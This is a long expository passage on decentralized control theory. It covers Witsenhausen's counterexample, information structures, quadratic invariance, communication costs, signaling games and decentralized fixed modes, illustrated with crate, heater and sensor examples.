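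The proof turns the team into a static one. Suppose the worker measures the crate's starting position x₀ with some noise and reads z = x₀ + noise, then pushes the crate by u₁. The operator learns z over a perfect link and also sees the crate's new position with noise v, as y = x₀ + u₁ + v. Because the operator knows the worker's rule, it can work out u₁ from z and subtract it from y. If z is 3 and the rule calls for a push of 2 metres, an operator who sees the crate at 5.4 subtracts 2 and gets 3.4. If the rule had called for a push of −1, the operator would have seen 2.4 and again recovered 3.4. The operator can recover the same two numbers, z and x₀ + v, under every rule, so the worker's choice of push cannot improve the operator's information. Radner's theorem then applies, and the operator's best rule is linear in z and y − u₁. Since u₁ is a multiple of z, that rule is also linear in z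 and y.

*Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures*, by Haoyi You and Kaiqing Zhang, extends the theorem to cases where some noise is absent or some actions carry no penalty. A linear optimum still exists, though it may not be the only one.

Partial nesting requires agents to share only some of their information. In Başar's setting, several agents act at a first stage and several at a second. The first group can keep their readings from one another, provided that every agent in the second group receives all of those readings. The designer can then solve each stage as a static team.

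Information must travel at least as fast as the effects of actions. A one-step sharing delay is therefore harmless if an action also takes one step to reach another agent's sensors, but a two-step delay is not.

Witsenhausen's problem fails the condition because the operator doesn't know x₀. Telling the operator the size of the push wouldn't fix this, because the condition is about what the worker knew. If the operator could measure the push perfectly, the worker could push by a millionth of x₀, and the operator could multiply the push by a million to recover x₀. Pushing by a billionth would lower the cost further, but the operator would learn nothing from a push of exactly zero. The designer can get the cost as close to zero as they like without reaching it, so no optimal pair exists.

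Sharing between the wrong agents doesn't help either. Grover and Sahai's *A Vector Version of Witsenhausen's Counterexample* studies what amounts to many crates on parallel rails. The workers pool their observations, and so do the operators, but the workers tell the operators nothing. As the number of crates grows, nonlinear rules can bring the cost per crate down to about k², or 0.04 in the standard case (k = 0.2, σ = 5). The best linear rules still cost 0.96, so the extra sharing has increased their disadvantage.

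### Finding the best linear rules is a separate problem

A designer who has settled on linear rules still has to find the best ones. This is easy if the search problem is convex, because any local minimum is then a global one. *Quadratic invariance*, a condition that Michael Rotkowitz and Sanjay Lall introduced in the 2000s, guarantees convexity.

The crate shows what can go wrong. Let the worker push by a·x₀ and let the operator place the hook at b·y. Since y = x₀ + a·x₀ + v,

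u₂ = b(x₀ + v) + ab·x₀.

The operator therefore responds to x₀ with weight ab. If the operator could see x₀, that weight could be any number c, and the cost would be a convex function of a, b and c. But the operator can't see x₀, so c must equal ab. This restricts the choices to a curved surface, on which a convex cost can have several local minima. In the standard case it has two, the linear pairs with gains 0.042 and 0.958.

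The general condition uses two matrices. K holds the agents' gains, with a zero wherever an agent cannot see a reading. G describes how actions affect readings. The information structure is quadratically invariant if, for every permitted K, the product KGK is also a permitted K. For the crate,

K = [a 0; 0 b], G = [0 0; 1 0], KGK = [0 0; ab 0],

with semicolons separating the rows. The product has ab in the bottom left corner, where K must have a zero because the operator cannot see the worker's reading.

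KGK represents a chain in which one reading shapes an action, the action changes another reading, and that reading shapes a second action. The agent taking the second action must be allowed to see the first reading. A computer can check this from the pattern of zeros alone. If each agent has one reading and one action, the check takes 16 yes-or-no tests for two agents and 10,000 for ten.

This condition closely resembles partial nesting, and Rotkowitz proved in 2008 that the two are equivalent wherever both are defined. The proof partly supports Witsenhausen's suspicion that the failure of linear rules is related to competing linear solutions.

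Quadratic invariance also covers loops, such as two agents who each affect what the other sees. It requires every agent in a loop to have access to all the information in it, so a designer can treat them as one agent. Rotkowitz sketched an argument that linear rules remain optimal in these cases but left a formal proof to later work.

The equivalence holds for LQG problems and concerns the information structure. Even when the search for the best linear rule is convex, a nonlinear rule may do better. Earlier sections described several cases where either the search is convex or the best linear rule is optimal overall, but not both.

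| Problem | Quadratically invariant? | Linear rules optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, LQG cost | Yes | Yes |
| One controller, cost set by the worst peak | Yes | Not always |
| Crate, k = 0.2, σ = 5 | No | No |
| Crate, k = 2, σ = 5 | No | Yes |
| Crate, worst-case ratio | No | Yes |

In the second row, a solver can reliably find the best linear controller without showing that a nonlinear one does better. A nonlinear controller can also do better in a case with no false dips. With k = 0.5 and σ = 5, the crate problem has only one locally best linear pair, with a cost of 0.96, while marks 5.5 metres apart give a cost of 0.81.

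### Giving the worker a radio

John Doyle also objected to the counterexample on the grounds that engineers can usually install a communication link. If the worker can radio x₀ to the operator before the hook comes down, the difficulty disappears. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, interpret Ho and Chu's result to mean that signalling through the system has no advantage if a noiseless link of unlimited capacity is faster than the system itself.

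Real links are noisy and have limited capacity. Kambiz Shoarinejad and colleagues studied a version of Witsenhausen's problem with a noisy side channel. Linear rules become optimal as the channel noise goes to zero, and the problem becomes the original one again as the noise grows without limit. For noise levels in between, Nuno Martins showed that nonlinear rules can still beat every pair of linear rules, in some cases without using the channel.

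In the standard case, if the radio reports x₀ with an error of variance 1, the same as the fog's, the best linear pair's cost falls to 0.41, from 0.96 without the radio. But a worker without a radio who pushes each crate to the nearest multiple of 7 metres achieves a cost of 0.186. The radio's typical error has to fall to about half a metre before a linear pair matches 0.167, the best known cost without a radio.

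No fixed level of radio accuracy is enough to make linear controllers optimal for all values of k and σ. With k = 0.01 and σ = 100, the best linear pair using the same radio has a cost of about 0.42, while using marks 10 metres apart has a cost of 0.0009 without any radio. If k keeps falling and σ keeps rising in proportion, the linear cost stays near 0.42 and the cost of using marks goes to zero.

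Linear rules use the radio inefficiently. Suppose the crate starts at 273.4 metres, and the operator can make out the hundreds and tens through the fog but not the units. A linear message is a scaled copy of the whole number, so most of its capacity goes to repeating digits the operator can already see. In Grover and Sahai's scheme, the worker radios the units and pushes the crate just far enough to remove the decimals, while the operator reads the hundreds and tens through the fog.

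A single bit from the worker can cut the total cost from 0.186 to 0.064. Suppose the marks are 3.5 metres apart and alternate between red and blue. The worker pushes the crate to the nearest mark and radios its colour. The operator only has to choose between marks of that colour, which are 7 metres apart, so misses are as rare as before. The pushes are half as long, which cuts the push cost to a quarter. If the bit instead reported which side of the centre the crate is on, it would help only near the centre.

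| What the operator receives, apart from the view | Rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Best linear pair | 0.96 |
| Nothing | Marks every 7 metres | 0.186 |
| x₀ with an error of variance 1 | Best linear pair | 0.41 |
| The colour of the mark (one bit) | Marks every 3.5 metres | 0.064 |
| x₀ exactly | Linear | 0 |

Martins's nonlinear scheme sends a linear message over the radio and uses marks on the rail, so the two channels carry largely the same information. Grover and Sahai show that their scheme can outperform it by an arbitrarily large factor when the radio's power grows in proportion to σ². For many crates handled together, they prove that their scheme is within a factor of 64 of the optimum for any k, σ and radio capacity, and they calculate that the factor is below 8. For a single crate, they have a constant factor for each fixed capacity, but none that holds for all capacities.

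A radio can only be used to report where the crate is, so it is still worthwhile for the worker to signal through the crate by pushing it to a position that is easier to describe.

### Deciding what to share

Links also cost money, so a team may have to decide which messages are worth sending. In Haoyi You and Zhang's linear-quadratic model, agents share some information by default and can pay to share more. The designer chooses the messages and the control rules together. They prove that optimal linear control rules exist under these conditions:

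- The default sharing is already partially nested.
- Fixed rules determine what the agents share by default, and each agent remembers everything it has learned.
- An action that doesn't affect the state never becomes part of anyone's later information.
- If an action does affect the state, the next reading of at least one other agent depends on it.
- The designer fixes the schedule of extra messages in advance.

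For each schedule, the designer solves a set of matrix equations to find the best linear rules, and then compares the schedules. In one example with two agents and two steps, there are 16 possible schedules, and each message adds 0.2 to the total cost. In the best schedule, agent 1 shares its reading at the first step and agent 2 shares its reading at the second. The total cost is 46.35, including 0.40 for the messages.

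Partial nesting, the third condition and the fourth each have a counterexample in which only that condition fails. For partial nesting, the counterexample is Witsenhausen's problem with the option to send messages, where each message adds σ² + 1 to the objective the agents minimize. The agents can keep the objective to σ² by doing nothing, so they never send a message, and the original problem remains.

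In the standard case, a team that buys x₀ for a price p has no other costs, so its total cost is p. The nonlinear rule with marks and sloping steps costs 0.167 without any message, so buying x₀ makes no sense above that price. A designer who considers only linear rules would pay up to 0.96. Grover and Sahai similarly argue that high-quality links may be unnecessary if the agents use nonlinear rules.

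In the counterexample for the third condition, one agent sees two independent numbers of variance 1 and can send the other agent a single number, without penalty and without affecting the system. The other agent has to match both numbers. A linear message can convey only one combination of the two, which leaves an error of 1. But if the first agent interleaves the digits of the two numbers, turning 12.34 and 56.78 into 1526.3748, the other agent can recover both exactly. This requires unlimited precision, so the example is more a mathematical caution than a practical scheme.

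Fixing the schedule matters because silence can carry information. If an agent reports its temperature only when it exceeds 3 degrees, the others can infer from silence that it is not above 3. Their belief is then a Gaussian with one side cut off. The method of You and Zhang avoids this by letting the decision to send depend only on what all the agents already know, including their past decisions about sending. The content of the message can still be private. The shared beliefs then stay Gaussian, so the calculation needs only a finite set of numbers.

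Liu and colleagues study the corresponding problem for systems with a finite number of states, where linearity plays no role and the difficulty is computational. If the default information sharing is nonclassical, finding a nearly optimal team strategy is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is because a high penalty on messages can leave the team with only the information it started with, as in the version of Witsenhausen's problem that penalizes communication.

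In finite systems, even sharing everything isn't enough to make planning easy. A team that shares all its information is in effect one agent with imperfect sensors, and planning for such an agent is also PSPACE-hard in general. Liu and colleagues therefore need more than partially nested default sharing:

- The agents' combined observations must distinguish between states. If two probability distributions over the states differ by some amount, the resulting distributions of observations must differ by at least a fixed fraction of it.
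- Decisions about what to send depend only on common information.
- Actions that cannot affect the state don't enter anyone's later information.
- If any one agent is left out, the others' combined observations still differ whenever the distribution over states does.
- The team problem at each single step has a polynomial-time solution.

Dropping the second or third condition makes the problem NP-hard, and dropping the fourth makes it PSPACE-hard. When all the conditions hold, the planning and learning algorithms run in quasi-polynomial time, for any fixed accuracy, under eight default sharing arrangements. In one, the agents share everything after one step. In another, a single agent controls the state and shares its information immediately, while the others share theirs after a fixed delay.

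They also ran the learning algorithm on two small test problems. In the first, where two agents must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, more sharing led to higher rewards. The second problem places two agents on a three-by-three grid. Their average reward over ten steps was 0.73 with a one-step sharing delay and no extra messages, 1.03 with extra messages after subtracting a small penalty for sending them, and only 0.15 with complete sharing and no penalty. Complete sharing cannot lower the best achievable reward, since agents can ignore what they don't need, so the low reward must come from the learning.

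### Checking a given system

A designer can test a system without solving it.

1. List every decision separately, including decisions that the same agent makes at different times. An agent that forgets counts as several agents.
2. For each pair of decisions, ask whether the earlier action can change anything the later agent observes, either directly or through other agents. Messages count as observations.
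3. Wherever it can, ask whether the later agent knows everything the earlier one knew when it acted. A noisy copy isn't enough, and neither is a record of the action alone.
4. If the answer is always yes and the problem is LQG, linear rules are optimal and the search for them is convex. If the dynamics, cost or noise are of another kind, the theorem gives no such guarantee.
5. If the answer is ever no, linear rules may still be optimal, but that now depends on the cost and the noise. Compare the price of supplying the missing information with the cost of the best nonlinear rules available, as well as with the cost of the linear ones.

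## What changes with longer chains, more agents or conflicting goals?

Witsenhausen's problem has two agents who act once each and want the same thing. Many real teams are larger, pass work along a chain, or disagree about the goal. Some of these changes widen the gap between linear and nonlinear controllers, while others, such as making the two agents opponents, close it.

### A line of workers

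Suppose the crate passes along a line of workers. The first worker sees exactly where it starts and pushes it. A second worker sees the new position through fog and pushes it again. The crane operator then sees the result through fresh fog. None of them knows what the others saw. With a single push, the second worker has to respond to the first worker's signal and send a new one to the operator. Zhu and Başar (2026) study lines of any length in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*.

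They restrict the workers to linear rules, which makes the problem much smaller. Every position then follows a bell curve centred on zero, so its variance P describes it completely. If a worker in fog of variance 1 pushes the crate back towards the centre by a fraction a of its apparent distance, the variance becomes

P′ = (1 − a)²P + a².

The last term is there because the worker also reacts to the fog's errors. The lowest cost from this worker onwards is

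F(P) = min over a of [k²a²(P + 1) + F_next(P′)],

and for the operator at the end of the line it is P/(P + 1). A computer can work backwards from the operator to the first worker while keeping track of one number, however long the line is. (The first worker sees no fog, so the formulas for that step omit the fog terms.)

The functions F are concave, meaning they flatten out as P grows. Minimising a concave function often leaves several local minima. With two workers and the standard values k = 0.2 and σ = 5, Zhu and Başar found three.

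| Plan | First worker removes | Second worker removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 95% of the distance | 5% of the apparent distance | 0.958 |
| Relay | 49% | 75% | 0.901 |
| Defer | 5% | 5% | 0.958 |

Under the relay plan, a crate that starts at 5 metres moves to 2.54. If the fog adds 0.4, the second worker sees the crate at 2.94 and pushes it back 2.2 metres, to about 0.34. Sharing the work this way lowers the best linear cost by about 6% compared with one worker.

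The relay plan is the best of the three only for σ between about 4.68 and 5.31. The cancel plan is best below that range, and the defer plan is best above it. The best gains jump at both ends. As σ rises past 4.68, the first worker should switch from pushing crates nearly all the way to the centre to pushing them about halfway. Doubling the variance of the fog between the two workers also removes the relay plan's advantage. A designer who tunes the gains from a single starting point, or doesn't retune them when conditions change, can easily end up with the wrong plan.

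As σ grows with k fixed, linear signalling stops being useful. Zhu and Başar prove that for a line of any fixed length, the best linear cost approaches the cost of leaving the crate alone until the operator acts. Squeezing a very wide range of positions would incur too large a penalty for the later workers, so the first worker would have to do it, at a penalty that grows with σ².

Marks still work in a line of any length, because the first worker can push the crate to a mark and the others can leave it there. The cost with marks is the same as for a single worker, while the linear cost approaches 1 as σ grows, so the ratio of the linear cost to the cost with marks still has no upper limit.

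For fixed k and σ, nobody knows whether adding workers widens or narrows the gap. In the standard case with two workers, the best linear cost is at least 5.4 times the optimum, because a cost of 0.167 can still be achieved if the second worker does nothing. A nonlinear rule for the second worker might bring the cost below 0.167. The only lower bound Zhu and Başar give for this case is zero, which would be the cost if each agent knew everything the earlier ones had seen.

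### Copies of copies

In the flag problem, where a worker signals a gauge reading with a flag and the operator guesses the reading, a pair of linear rules is always optimal. That can change if the message passes through more agents. Lipsa and Martins, in *Finite Horizon Optimal Memoryless Control of a Delay in Gaussian Noise*, consider a series of agents that has to preserve a number by copying it. Each agent sees only a noisy view of the latest copy, and writing larger values is penalized more. The last agent has to guess the original number.

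They prove that linear rules are optimal if there are one or two readings. For longer series, a rule that writes only two values can do better. In their example with seven readings, and so six copies, the best linear cost is 0.9485 and the two-valued cost is 0.8222. (These figures correspond to a noise variance of 0.1. The noise level printed in the paper doesn't reproduce them.)

A linear copyist passes on the noise along with the number, so errors build up. A two-valued copyist writes a fixed positive value if the last copy looks positive and the negative of that value otherwise. This discards the size of the number at the first step, but each later copyist removes almost all the noise and misreads the sign only about once in 140 attempts. The formulas in the paper show how the comparison between the two methods changes with the number of copies. The table gives the share of the original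 number's variance that the final guess recovers when both methods use the same effort per copy.

| Copies | Linear | Two-valued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 56% |
| 3 | 57% | 53% |
| 4 | 49% | 52% |
| 6 | 36% | 49% |
| 10 | 19% | 43% |

Here the gap does grow with the length of the chain, at least until the total penalty for copying is so large that guessing blindly is better. The gap may be larger than the table shows, since Lipsa and Martins don't know the best rule for more than two readings. Their example also limits what a designer can conclude from Bansal and Başar's condition for two-agent teams, because a problem can meet that condition at two steps and still need nonlinear rules at seven.

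Linear rules can remain optimal over many steps if the controller remembers what it has received. Başar describes a system in which, at every step, a sensor decides what to send over a noisy channel and a controller acts on everything it has received so far. The sensor sees the state and the controller doesn't, so the information structure is nonclassical. The optimal rules for both are still linear when the state is a single number, but generally not when it consists of several numbers.

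### Two sensors that see the same thing

Adding an agent can make linear strategies suboptimal even with only one step of signalling. Yüksel and Tatikonda (2009), in *A Counterexample in Distributed Optimal Sensing and Control*, consider a controller with two sensors that measure the same quantity, each with its own error. Each sensor has limited power and reports over its own noisy channel. With a single sensor, the best report is a scaled copy of the measurement.

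With two sensors, linear rules send the controller nearly the same number twice, so the second report helps mainly by letting the controller average out some of the noise. Yüksel and Tatikonda instead have one sensor report whether the quantity is positive or negative and the other report its size. For a bell curve centred on zero, the sign and the size are independent, so neither report repeats the other. In their example, this brings the cost to 5.36 or less, compared with 5.51 for the best linear scheme.

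The saving is less than 3%, far smaller than in the crate problem, although the best nonlinear scheme may save more. The gap is zero with one sensor and positive with two, but the example doesn't show how it changes with more.

### Very large teams

Linear rules do much better in large teams of interchangeable agents. In *mean-field* models of such teams, each agent affects the others only through group averages. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (2016) proves that linear rules are optimal if every agent sees its own state exactly and knows the group's average state. The agents don't know one another's individual states, so the information structure is nonclassical. The result doesn't require Gaussian noise.

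Think of a hundred identical rooms that share a boiler. Each room's temperature is the building's average plus that room's difference from the average. The designer can solve one control problem for the average and another for the differences, and then give every room the same rule:

action = K × (own temperature − average) + L × average.

A central controller that saw every thermometer would choose the same actions. *Team-Optimal Solution of Finite Number of Mean-Field Coupled LQG Subsystems* (2020) concludes that these teams gain nothing by sharing more than the average. The agents therefore have no reason to signal to each other.

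For this kind of team, linear rules are optimal when the agents can see the average for every group. If they can't see the average for some group, they can use a prediction of it. Linear rules are then approximately optimal, with an error inversely proportional to the size of the group.

The crate problem violates these assumptions because the worker and the operator have different jobs and the operator can't see the crate's position exactly. Adding more agents doesn't by itself fix the second problem. *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2026) studies a large team of N agents who all get private, noisy views of one hidden state. It shows that giving every agent the same rule makes the team's result worse than the optimum by at most a constant divided by √N. The constant can grow exponentially with the length of the history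 the rule uses.

The shared rule may also have to be random. If the team does best when half its members act and half wait, identical agents with identical readings need something like a coin toss to decide who acts. Bayraktar and Kara allow nonlinear dynamics and don't compare linear rules with others, so the size of the gap between linear rules and the best rules in their setting is unknown.

### An opponent instead of a partner

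Başar also considers what happens if the worker wants the operator to miss. The worker now maximises

the average of (miss)² − k²(push)²,

and the operator minimises it. The information is the same as in Witsenhausen's problem. This *zero-sum* game has exactly one *saddle point*, a pair of rules from which neither side can gain by deviating, and both rules are linear. This is true for every positive k and σ.

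In the standard case, the worker multiplies the starting position by about 1.034, and the operator aims at 96.4% of the crate's apparent position. The worker gains very little by moving the crate, since the value of the game is 0.963, compared with 0.962 if the crate stays where it is.

Part of the explanation is that a hostile worker wants the crate's position to keep following a bell curve, which makes the crate hard to locate, and a linear rule preserves that curve with the least pushing.

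Opponents also can't fall into the best-reply trap, because whatever one gains the other loses, so they have no joint improvement to miss. A linear pair that passes the one-at-a-time test is therefore a full solution to the game, and the gap between linear and nonlinear rules is zero. Başar notes that the result extends to a worker with a noisy view and to positions with several coordinates, where the corresponding team problem is still unsolved.

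### A partner with a slightly different aim

Most conflicts are only partial. Suppose a sensor measures a temperature that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 degrees and sends a message to a heater. The heater is designed to estimate the temperature accurately, but the sensor's owner has set up the sensor to aim for an estimate one degree too low, so that the room gets more heat. Messages carry no penalty and arrive without noise.

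If the heater believed the reports, the sensor would do best to subtract a degree. A heater that expected this would add the degree back, and the sensor would then subtract two. No linear rule ends this cycle, but a coarse report can. The sensor reports only whether the temperature is below or above 7, and the heater assumes 3.5 or 8.5 accordingly. At exactly 7 degrees, the sensor's preferred estimate is 6, which is halfway between 3.5 and 8.5, so it has no reason to misreport temperatures on either side of 7.

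*Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2015) extends this result of Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to any distribution of a single number. In every equilibrium, the sender's message reveals only which interval contains the number, and the receiver's possible estimates are more than twice the bias apart. Linear equilibria are possible when the sender reports several quantities. For example, if the sensor also reports humidity and has no bias about it, it can report the humidity exactly.

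These intervals make lying unattractive, and they are needed even when there is no noise. The marks on the rail look similar, but their purpose is to make a message easier to read through noise. We can't measure the gap between a linear rule and the best nonlinear equilibrium here, because no informative linear equilibrium exists.

Linear equilibria return when there is noise and a penalty for signalling. In the flag problem with k = 0.2 and σ = 5, suppose the worker wants the operator's guess to be 1 metre too low. As long as k² is below σ², there is exactly one informative equilibrium with affine rules. There, the worker shifts every flag 24.5 metres to the left, and the operator expects this and corrects for the whole shift. The operator's cost is 1, the same as if they had agreed. The worker's cost is 26.96, slightly more than the 26 it would have if it sent no signal and the operator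 guessed blindly.

If the two minimised the sum of their costs, that sum would be 3.29, not 27.96. The conflict raises the total cost far more here than using linear instead of nonlinear rules does in most of the team problems. When k² is at least σ², no informative equilibrium of any kind exists. When k² is smaller, the theorem doesn't rule out nonlinear equilibria, so their advantage, if any, is unknown.

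Commitment removes most of these difficulties. If the worker must announce a rule in advance and stick to it, shifting the flag is pointless, and the only equilibrium is linear. *Quadratic Signaling Games with Channel Combining Ratio* (Sarıtaş, Stavrou and colleagues, 2021) found that this holds even when the receiver has its own noisy view of the original number. Over several rounds without commitment, affine rules are still best replies to affine rules, but *Dynamic Signaling Games with Quadratic Criteria under Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria* (2017) points out that this doesn't guarantee an equilibrium in which the signals carry any information.

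Whether linear rules are enough also depends on how the agents disagree. *Quadratic Privacy-Signaling Games and the MMSE Information Bottleneck Problem for Gaussian Sources* (2020) reports a linear equilibrium when the sender wants to protect its privacy but not to bias the receiver. Agents who disagree about probabilities, however, can need nonlinear rules. In *Quadratic Signaling with Prior Mismatch at an Encoder and Decoder* (2021), the sender and receiver hold different beliefs about how widely the number varies. In one example, the sender's loss is 5.90 if it sends only the number's sign, compared with 6.12 under its best affine rule. In simulations, this advantage appeared when the two beliefs were very different.

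### Games that go on for many steps

When agents with different quadratic costs interact repeatedly, sharing information helps in much the same way as in a team. Başar reports that if later agents receive all the measurements of earlier ones, the game has a unique equilibrium, which is linear. The agents should pass on their measurements but not their actions, because sharing actions as well, though harmless in a team, can create additional equilibria in a game.

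Without such sharing, each player has to estimate what the other believes, what the other thinks it believes, and so on. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies a zero-sum chase in which the pursuer and the evader each have private, noisy measurements. Neither can subtract the other's unknown actions from its estimate, so estimation and control can no longer be treated separately. To keep the problem manageable, the paper limits both players to linear strategies and assumes that each takes the other's estimate to be the same as its own. The algorithm alternates between updating the filters and the gains until neither changes.

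A slower method places no limit on the levels of belief. Its values for the game differed from this shortcut's by 1% when both players had equally good sensors, by 8% when the pursuer could see almost perfectly and the evader was almost blind, and by 4% in the reverse case, where the evader's control penalty was also different.

Both methods use linear strategies, so these percentages don't measure the gap between linear and nonlinear ones. Against an opponent with a fixed linear strategy, a player with perfect memory faces an ordinary LQG problem, so its best reply, even among nonlinear strategies, is linear. If the slower method has converged, its result is therefore a saddle point, and neither player can do better by switching to a nonlinear strategy. In games with no linear saddle point, the gap is unknown.

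Players behave differently when private information comes in a few distinct types. A footballer who knows which of two targets the team is attacking shouldn't reveal it immediately. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) builds on results showing that the informed player can play optimally by randomising among no more actions than there are possible types. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026), the informed player first acts to conceal its type. Once its type is clear, both sides use ordinary linear feedback. Linear rules are therefore optimal in the second phase, but neither paper measures how much a player would lose by using them throughout.

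An opponent can supply information that a team's members can't send one another. Falco (2026), in *How a group that cannot communicate knows itself by its enemy*, models hunters who each have a partial view and watch an animal that sees the whole situation. The animal's movement may reveal what the hunters need to know, but it may also mislead them. The hunters agree beforehand on how strongly to react to the movement, and the animal knows their rule.

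In the Gaussian version, the hunters do as well as a fully informed team if the animal cares enough about its own escape. The required level of concern rises in proportion to the number of hunters, because one deceptive movement fools all of them. If the animal cares less, the hunters should promise to react less strongly to its movement. Suppose its concern is 4/9 of the required level, and the hidden quantity and each hunter's error both have variance 1. Each hunter should then put two thirds of the weight on the animal's movement and one third on its own view. The animal then has no reason to lie, and the hunters' average squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.11.

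This optimal rule is linear. If the animal cares still less about escaping, giving every hunter the same linear rule is no longer enough. The hunters have to add private randomness to their reactions or trust the animal to different degrees. A single hunter with no view of its own can't use the second option, and it does strictly worse under any rule without randomness.

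## Which guarantees survive if linear controllers are kept?

A designer who chooses linear controllers without knowing whether nonlinear ones would do better gives up the guarantee of optimal performance. The designer can still find out whether the system stays within bounds, how much it varies and how far a limited disturbance can push it. Witsenhausen's counterexample doesn't undermine these results, because they describe how the system behaves under the chosen controllers, and the counterexample shows only that better controllers can exist.

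### Checking fixed controllers

Suppose two heaters serve one room. Each has its own thermometer, and neither sees the other's reading. Heater 1 applies −g₁ times its reading and heater 2 applies −g₂ times its own. Substituting these rules into the room's equation gives

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − g₁ − g₂)xₜ + wₜ − g₁v₁ − g₂v₂,

where w is the effect of the weather and v₁ and v₂ are the thermometer errors. This is an ordinary linear system, and it is stable if 1 − g₁ − g₂ lies between −1 and 1. With both gains at 0.3, the multiplier is 0.4. If every disturbance has variance 1, the temperature settles to a variance of 1.18/(1 − 0.16), or about 1.40. If instead no disturbance ever exceeds one degree, the error eventually stays below 1.6/(1 − 0.4), or about 2.7 degrees.

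What each heater can observe determines which gains must be zero, but once the gains are set, these calculations don't depend on the information structure. With more states, the multiplier becomes a matrix, and the system is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues have size below 1. If the controllers have memory, the designer adds it to the state. *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* (Alavian and Rotkowitz, 2017) gives the resulting matrix for any pattern of who observes what. The variance calculation uses only the noise's variance and its independence from one step to the next, so the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian.

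The stability check has to cover the whole team. A heater with a gain of 1.2 is stable on its own because it multiplies the temperature error by −0.2 each hour. Two of these heaters together multiply the error by −1.4 each hour, so a one-degree error grows to 29 degrees in ten hours.

The same formula shows how much error in the model the controllers can tolerate. With gains of 0.3, the room stays stable even if both heaters are three times as strong as the designer thought.

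The crate problem ends after two actions, so nothing in it can grow without limit. The corresponding guarantee is the linear pair's cost, which is 0.96 in the standard case (k = 0.2, σ = 5). That figure remains correct even though other pairs have lower costs.

### Instability that no fixed gains can remove

Sometimes there are no stabilising linear controllers to check. Consider three quantities that change as follows, with a prime marking the value at the next step:

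x₁′ = x₂ + x₃ + u₁

x₂′ = x₁ + 2x₂

x₃′ = 2x₃ + u₂

Agent 1 sees only x₂ and applies u₁ = k₁x₂. Agent 2 sees only x₁ and applies u₂ = k₂x₁. The matrix for the whole system is then

[0, 1 + k₁, 1; 1, 2, 0; k₂, 0, 2].

Now follow the combination k₂x₂ − x₃. At the next step it equals

k₂(x₁ + 2x₂) − (2x₃ + k₂x₁) = 2(k₂x₂ − x₃).

It doubles at every step, whatever the two gains are. A single controller with both readings could stabilise this system, but these two agents can't do it with fixed gains.

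The eigenvalue 2 is a *decentralised fixed mode*, which S. H. Wang and E. J. Davison introduced as a concept in 1973. They found that giving the agents memory doesn't help as long as their rules stay linear and don't change with time. They also found that if every fixed mode is stable, some set of linear controllers with memory stabilises the system. Wang and Davison proved only the first steps and considered only agents with entirely separate readings. Alavian and Rotkowitz supplied the missing induction and extended the results to every information structure.

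*Network Coding meets Decentralized Control* (Park and Sahai, 2013) interprets a fixed mode as a limit on communication. Linear controllers pass information to each other through the system they control, and a fixed mode is unstable behaviour for which too little information gets through.

Gains that change with time can get more through. The following four-step cycle brings the example to rest from any starting point.

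| Step | Agent 1 multiplies x₂ by | Agent 2 multiplies x₁ by | State afterwards, starting from (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | (1, 3, 2) |
| 2 | 3 | −4 | (14, 7, 0) |
| 3 | −9 | 0 | (−56, 28, 0) |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

At the first step, agent 1 cancels x₂'s contribution to x₁, so x₁ takes the old value of x₃ and agent 2 can read it. Agent 2 removes x₃ at the second step, and agent 1 uses the remaining steps to remove whatever remains. The agents must share a clock, and the state swings as far as −56 along the way.

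Anderson and Moore (1981), in *Time-Varying Feedback Laws for Decentralized Control*, proved that periodic gains work for a broad class of such systems. When all but one agent vary their gains, the last agent can observe and control everything, provided it knows the others' rules. According to Lavaei and Aghdam, agents in many systems need only take readings at intervals and hold their actions constant in between.

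Some fixed modes can't be removed by any decentralised controller. This happens, for example, when one agent can see a growing fault but can't act on it, another can act on it but can't see it, and nothing the first agent does ever reaches the second agent's sensors. Gong and Aldeen prove in *Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems* (1997) that fixed modes caused by this kind of one-way influence are the only ones that no decentralised controller can remove, even a nonlinear or time-varying one. The problem can be fixed by adding a sensor or link.

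Nonlinearity alone may not be enough for the others. In *Decentralized Control with Input Saturation*, Stoorvogel, Minteer and Deliu examine a three-state system that time-varying controllers can stabilise. They show that fixed nonlinear rules fail if each agent has no memory or the agents' memory is limited to a single number. They conjecture that more memory wouldn't help.

### Learning the gains

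Even when stabilising gains exist, a learning algorithm may have trouble finding good ones. Take a simpler system,

x₁′ = 1.2x₁ + u₁

x₂′ = u₂,

in which agent 1 again sees only x₂ and agent 2 only x₁. Agent 2 has to write x₁ into x₂ so that agent 1 can correct it. The system is stable exactly when the product k₁k₂ lies between −1 and −0.2. One gain must therefore be positive and the other negative, which leaves two conventions. Agent 2 can copy x₁ with its sign unchanged and agent 1 subtract, for example with k₂ = 1 and k₁ = −0.36. Or agent 2 can reverse the sign and agent 1 add, with k₂ = −1 and k₁ = 0.36.

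No continuous path of stabilising gains connects the two conventions, because one of the gains would have to pass through zero. An algorithm that takes small steps and keeps the system stable therefore ends with the convention it started with. Ten separate such pairs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 disconnected sets of stabilising gains.

This small system also shows that linear controllers can depend on a shared convention. If agent 1 uses one convention and agent 2 the other, x₁ eventually grows by 45% per step. The same happens if both agents switch conventions together at every step, because agent 1 then reads each message under a different convention from the one agent 2 used to write it. Each pair of gains passes the stability check, but the check applies only to fixed gains, so agents that keep learning while they operate need a separate guarantee.

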